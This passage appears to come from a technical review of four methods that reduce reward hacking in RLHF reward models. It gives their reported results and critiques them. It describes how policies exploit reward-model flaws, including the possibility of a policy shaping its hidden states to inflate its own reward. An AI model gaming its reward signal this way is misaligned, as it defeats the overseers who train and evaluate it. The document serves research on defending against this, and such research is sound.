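**Off-policy correction.** Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model during policy training, using the original preference pairs. They give more weight to pairs that the current policy π would be more likely to produce than the starting policy ρ:

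weight = [π(chosen) π(rejected)] / [ρ(chosen) ρ(rejected)].

On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate rose from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6% with the correction, averaged over three seeds.

Much of that gain may come from measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which Ackermann and colleagues also do after each retraining. In a single-seed test, PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with only the new KL reference reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To keep the weights stable, they raise the ratios to the power 0.001, so even a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely gets only about 1.1 times the weight.

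Huang and colleagues' method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's last-layer hidden states as extra input. R2M also updates a small attention module and the scoring head in each training round. It uses the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt as a new preference pair, so it needs no further labels.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 34.5%, and the answers became shorter. Updating the head in a similar way without the hidden states gave 31.0%, and replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, so the hidden states carry useful information. But the new labels come from the reward model's own scores, so a response that reaches the top of its group because of a flaw in those scores becomes a training example. The policy might also learn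 to produce hidden states that raise its reward. The experiments did not track a gold score past its peak, so they do not rule out either risk.

**Sparse Bayesian heads.** *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the linear head with a set of non-negative factors. The reward is θ·Φ, where θ measures how strongly each factor is present in a response and Φ is the factor's weight across all responses. Training treats both as uncertain and pushes most of their values towards zero, so the reward depends on few factors. With 40,000 pairs and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone, accuracy on HHH-Alignment rose from 70.3% to 83.6%. On difficult RM-Bench pairs, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123.

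The PPO results are less convincing. Duan and colleagues report that average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 75.0% for one policy and from 55.7% to 62.3% for another. But the individual scores they list for the untrained policies average 67.5% and 62.1%, which makes the gains 7.5 and 0.2 points. About two thirds of the larger gain came from one trivia test. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained policy's in 51% of judgements and the original model's in 31%. That comparison did not include a policy trained against an ordinary reward model.

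**Discounting fragile rewards.** Ono and colleagues' remedy, SignCert-PO, acts on the policy update. It calculates the smallest change in the head's weights that would move a response's reward to the other side of its group's average, and so reverse the direction of its update:

Δ = |A| / ‖f − f̄‖,

where A is the reward minus the group average, f is the response's feature vector and f̄ is the group's average feature vector. It then multiplies the update by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and two responses both have A = 0.6, but one lies 2 units from the average features and the other 12. Their values of Δ are 0.3 and 0.05, so the first keeps two thirds of its update and the second has its update reversed. The method therefore distrusts unusual responses, including any that are unusually good.

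It needs no new labels and almost no extra computation. Besides the summarisation result, it raised the win rate on AlpacaFarm from 26.9% to 48.6% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. It gave no gain on summaries with a policy of the same size (66.0% against 66.9%). It also failed to prevent a collapse when the KL penalty was very small.

All four methods could work with several heads, with some restrictions:

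| Method | Use with several heads |
|---|---|
| Off-policy correction | Can weight both the preference and rating losses, but needs each response's probability under the model that wrote it |
| R2M | Every head can read the combined features, but the new pairs train only the preference head |
| Sparse Bayesian head | Can replace the preference head while the other heads stay linear |
| SignCert-PO | The formula holds for a weighted sum of linear heads, including weights that depend on the prompt, but not for their minimum |

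Researchers have tested two relevant combinations. Duan and colleagues added their sparse head to GRM, which raised its HHH-Alignment accuracy from 78.7% to 82.4%. The sparse head alone reached 83.6%, so adding GRM's text head did not help on this test. Ono and colleagues combined SignCert-PO with off-policy correction on the summarisation task and reached 62.3% in a single run, against 60.0% for SignCert-PO alone and 57.6% for the correction alone. A change of seed could produce the 2.3-point difference from SignCert-PO alone.
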